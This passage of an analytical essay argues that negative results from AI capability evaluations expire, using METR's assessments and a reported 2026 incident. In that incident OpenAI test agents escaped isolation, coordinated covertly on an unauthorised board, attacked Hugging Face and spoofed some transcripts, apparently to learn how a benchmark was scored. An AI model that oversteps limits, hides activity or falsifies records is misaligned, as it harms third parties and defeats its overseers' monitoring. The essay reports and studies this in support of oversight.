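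Those two statements are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attempt needs five steps in a row and that a model has the same chance of passing each one, given that it has passed the earlier ones. If that chance is 5 per cent, the model succeeds about once in 3.2 million attempts. At 60 per cent, it succeeds 8 per cent of the time, which is still unlikely. At 90 per cent, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time. So "unlikely to succeed" could have been correct throughout those two years, even as the chance of success grew about 250,000-fold, and could stop being correct after one more improvement of ordinary size.

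As with Mueller's barriers, the real steps may be linked, and nobody knows how many there are. But a defender who looks only at whether the complete task succeeded would miss most of the change, and would miss the earlier warning from scores on the task's parts.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent has some dangerous ability. A test detects the ability 80 per cent of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. Of 100 such agents, 20 have the ability, and the test catches 16 of them. The other 4 pass, along with the 80 agents that lack the ability. An agent that passes therefore still has a 4 in 84 chance, or just under 5 per cent, of having the ability.

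Now suppose that weak elicitation reduces the detection rate to 40 per cent. The test misses 12 of the 20 agents that have the ability, so 92 agents pass in total. The probability that an agent that passes has the ability is 12 in 92, or 13 per cent, not much lower than the 20 per cent the defender started with.

In general, if p is the starting probability and d the detection rate, a negative result leaves

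p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

A defender can partly make up for a weak test by adding others. If two tests each detect the ability 40 per cent of the time and fail for unrelated reasons, passing both reduces the probability to about 8 per cent. If both fail because the model recognises tests, or because the testers used the same basic set-up, the second test barely lowers the probability from the roughly 13 per cent left by the first. A dozen benchmarks run in the same way may therefore provide little more evidence than one. METR's use of different kinds of evidence, including company records and a researcher working inside Anthropic, was more valuable than the same number of extra benchmarks would have been.

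The example also assumes that the defender knows d, but testers rarely do. They could estimate it by training a model to hide a known ability and counting how often their tests find it, although a model that learned to hide an ability on its own might be harder to catch.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing code. They also compromised a customer of another company, Modal. Two METR staff members, including Ajeya Cotra, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to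 stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) reports that nobody identified the activity for days.

The attack began about four months after METR's assessment window closed, but it did not show that METR had been wrong. It bears more on how long METR's finding stayed useful than on whether it was true, because the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, were newer than those METR had examined in February and March. METR had called small rogue deployments plausible and predicted that the danger would grow. The limits it described were on agents' ability to hide from an active investigation and to survive a determined shutdown. The agents in this attack went unnoticed for several days, which tested neither ability.

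It is debatable whether this was a rogue deployment in METR's sense. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, but it had not authorized the message board or the attack and at first didn't know about them. The safeguards were also unusually weak because, by Branch's account, OpenAI had deliberately left some off for the evaluation. An analyst who had looked only at the safeguards on ordinary internal work would have overestimated how well OpenAI could contain these agents.

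The agents' apparent aim was modest. According to OpenAI's early account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they wanted the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. According to noze's summary of METR's reconstruction, they wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Either aim fits the pattern METR had described in the spring, of agents overstepping limits to complete a task. Someone who expected trouble only from an AI system that wanted power would not have expected this behavior.

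The attack weakens one of METR's later reassurances. On 26 June METR took OpenAI's detection of overt misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol as a good sign that the company could catch worse behaviour. Within weeks the same model took part in an attack that lasted for days. This doesn't strictly contradict METR, which was praising OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary internal use, but good monitoring in one part of a company evidently doesn't guarantee it in another.

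The records of the attack are also unreliable. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. METR had judged that monitors could probably catch agents, partly because the agents' written reasoning was readable. That reason holds only if the transcripts are also genuine.

### Newer assessments

METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, but no repeat seems to have appeared by late November. METR did publish several narrower assessments, on terms that varied considerably.

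*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers part of Anthropic's August assessment of its own models. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and expected later ones to have different terms. In November, METR published a much deeper investigation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

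| METR's assessment | What METR could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models and non-public information | Could redact or leave silently, but not veto the public report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact (made no redactions) |
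| Anthropic on automated research, November | A private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The November review concerns Anthropic's finding that its own models lacked a particular capability. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

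By October, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The range extends well below two, so METR could not show that Anthropic had reached the twofold threshold, but Anthropic could not easily rule it out either. Outsiders are even less able to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

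The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. This finding is about research speed, but it affects how quickly a finding on rogue deployments goes out of date.

Tests of public models give a delayed picture of what companies have internally, and these tests are becoming less informative. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and their title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". AISI has found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete is doubling faster than before, and that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends.

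### How long a finding should count

The calculation with the 20 per cent starting probability can be extended to estimate how long a negative result stays useful. Suppose that an agent without the ability has some chance of gaining it each month, as developers release new models and build better tools. A negative result lowers the probability that the ability exists, but the probability then rises over time. The table shows how long it takes to return to 20 per cent, when the defender knows no more than before the test.

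| Chance of gaining the ability each month | After a test that detects it 80% of the time | After a test that detects it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 10% | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |

The monthly chances are invented, but they show why a better test cannot fully make up for fast progress. At 10 per cent a month, even the good test is no longer useful after about seven weeks. METR's report on the spring models came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed. A defender should also act well before the probability returns to its starting point, since they presumably had a reason to want it lower.

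Another way to set a date is to estimate how long agents will take to reach the required ability. Suppose a threat requires tasks that take a person 48 hours, and the best agents manage 12-hour tasks, which leaves them two doublings short. AISI's report estimated that the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks was at most about eight months. At that pace the gap would close in 16 months, and at twice the pace it would close in eight. Within that period, testers need weeks to run the tests and publish the results, and defenders need time to respond. The estimate depends just as much on the starting figure. If the true horizon is near 66 hours, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the gap has already closed.

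A finding needs conditions as well as a date, because some changes can make it obsolete overnight. METR had already attached conditions to its earlier judgement that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or rogue replication. It extended that judgement to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was on trend and it involved no risk-critical changes to "affordances, architectures or training incentives".

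Those conditions make good triggers for a retest. Affordances are what a model can access and use. If agents that used to work alone can now talk to a thousand others, the old result no longer applies, even if the model hasn't changed. A new architecture could let models do hard reasoning without writing it down, which would undermine METR's reason for expecting monitors to work. Training could undermine it too. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since doing so could teach the model to conceal its intentions. A company that changed this policy ought to retest even if every capability score stayed the same.

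Outside results should also trigger a retest. If somebody gets an old model to do what testers thought it couldn't, the testers' other negative results for that model become suspect. A serious incident should trigger a retest too. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into why agents misbehave, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had already collected 44 incidents in its spring report, so requiring a full retest after every incident would be unworkable. Companies would need to set a severity threshold in advance, when they have less reason to play an incident down.

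Public release is a poor trigger for assessing threats inside a company, because staff may use a model for months before customers see it, if they ever do. The four-company exercise therefore assessed each company as a whole at a given time, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically. METR's deep investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic trained three models in roughly four months, so nobody could study each new model that thoroughly before the next one arrived. It would be more practical to run quick tests on every important internal model and keep the long investigations for a fixed schedule or an alarming result.

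Frequent retesting also takes up the companies' time, and most retests would probably find nothing new. A finding about a harmless limitation, such as an agent's inability to plan a good holiday, doesn't need an expiry date. Retesting is worthwhile when a company uses a finding to justify going without a safeguard.

Once testers can no longer show that a company's agents are unable to cause harm, the company has to show instead that they won't attempt it or that its safeguards would stop them. METR expects alignment, whether a model's aims match what people want, to matter more as capabilities grow. Safeguards will also be hard to check. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents now work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators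 Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Those monitors need testing for the same reasons the agents do.

When a finding that an AI agent cannot do something expires, a company should record the agent's ability as "unknown" until somebody retests it. The expiry does not show that the agent has become dangerous. Somebody also has to be responsible for the retest, whereas nobody was responsible for reviewing the advice on torpedo nets at Pearl Harbor.
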